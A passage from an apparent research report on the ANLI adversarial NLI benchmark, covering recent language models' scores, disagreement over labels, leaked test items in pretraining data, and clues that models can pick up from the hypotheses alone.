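| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
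| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on ANLI | 56.1 | – |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 |

The same average is 57.6 for RoBERTa-large with ALUM and 58.9 for InfoBERT with FreeLB. Both had trained on more than 160,000 ANLI items, many written by the same people who wrote the test items. Qwen3.8-27B, given only an instruction, scored 16 points higher than InfoBERT with FreeLB. Fine-tuning still helps a lot. In the CreAT experiments, standard DeBERTa-large, a far smaller model, scored 68.1 after training on ANLI and MNLI, higher than five of the eight newer models.

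These scores probably understate what current models can do. The eight models don't include the strongest of late 2026, and only Grok 4.7 reasoned before it answered. Some of the others choose one label too often, which lowers their accuracy even when they can tell the items apart. Grok's score is less precise because it covers only the first 400 items of each task.

### Disagreement about the labels

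Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong or ambiguous labels. The expert working with Williams and colleagues rejected 2% to 3% of the labels. If those were the only faults, a perfect model would score about 97%. But they also found items for which several labels seemed reasonable. In one, the premise describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film and the hypothesis gives its age as seven "this year", so the answer depends on the month the film was broadcast and when the hypothesis was written.

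ANLI's method makes such items more likely because it selects items on which the writer and a model disagree. In rounds 2 and 3, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. Some doubtful items may still have survived, since an item could be kept even if one of three verifiers dissented. One verifier chose "neutral" even for the item about melee weapons, which seems a plain contradiction.

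Nobody appears to have measured ANLI's ceiling directly. ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels per item, covers parts of SNLI and MNLI but not ANLI. Madaan and colleagues used it to rescore Llama 3.1 405B on an unusually difficult part of MNLI. Replacing the original labels with the majority's choice raised accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%. They also read 40 of the model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. Ambiguity on that scale would lower ANLI's ceiling well below 97%, but it probably doesn't explain a score of 60%, since other models score 15 points higher on the same labels.

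### Leaked test items

ANLI has been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen it in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the pretraining text of OLMo 2, which closely precedes OLMo 3, for runs of 13 word pieces from the test items. They found matches for about 72% of the premises (the passages) in rounds 1 and 2 and 34% in round 3, which is unsurprising because most of the premises come from Wikipedia. Of the 719 hypotheses (the statements the model has to judge) that were long enough to check, only 18 had matches.

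Madaan and colleagues found no sign that leakage had raised the scores of the two models they trained. Their check is less informative for ANLI than for other tests because almost every ANLI item shared at least one short phrase with the training text, leaving very few clean items for comparison.

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) notes that other researchers had reported overlap between ANLI and training data but no leaked labels. It argues that ANLI would remain difficult even if models had seen some of it. That is true of a model that has seen only the premises, but one that had memorised items with their labels could answer them easily, however hard they were for BERT. Searches of pretraining text would also not detect whether a developer had used ANLI's public training set at a later stage. Such training would make a score with no examples in the prompt much less impressive.

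### What the newer scores say about human attackers

A higher ANLI score could still come partly from clues in the hypotheses. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the premises and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. For the six models they could score this way, between 15% and 37% remained, with GPT-4o keeping the most. With no premise to compare with the hypothesis, the models may have relied on patterns in its wording or on factual knowledge, since many hypotheses concern real people and places.

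Most of the advantage depends on the content of the text, though. With all the nouns removed, the seven models that answer directly kept only 14% to 29% of their advantage on ANLI, compared with 36% to 70% on MNLI. The eight models also scored 93% to 98% on 148 new items that the team designed to avoid the best-known clues in hypotheses. The team wrote these items after the models were trained, so leakage can't explain the scores, but it didn't write them to fool a model.

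Annotators wrote ANLI's items to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. Grok answered 78% of the items in its sample correctly, but this doesn't measure how often new attacks written against Grok would succeed.
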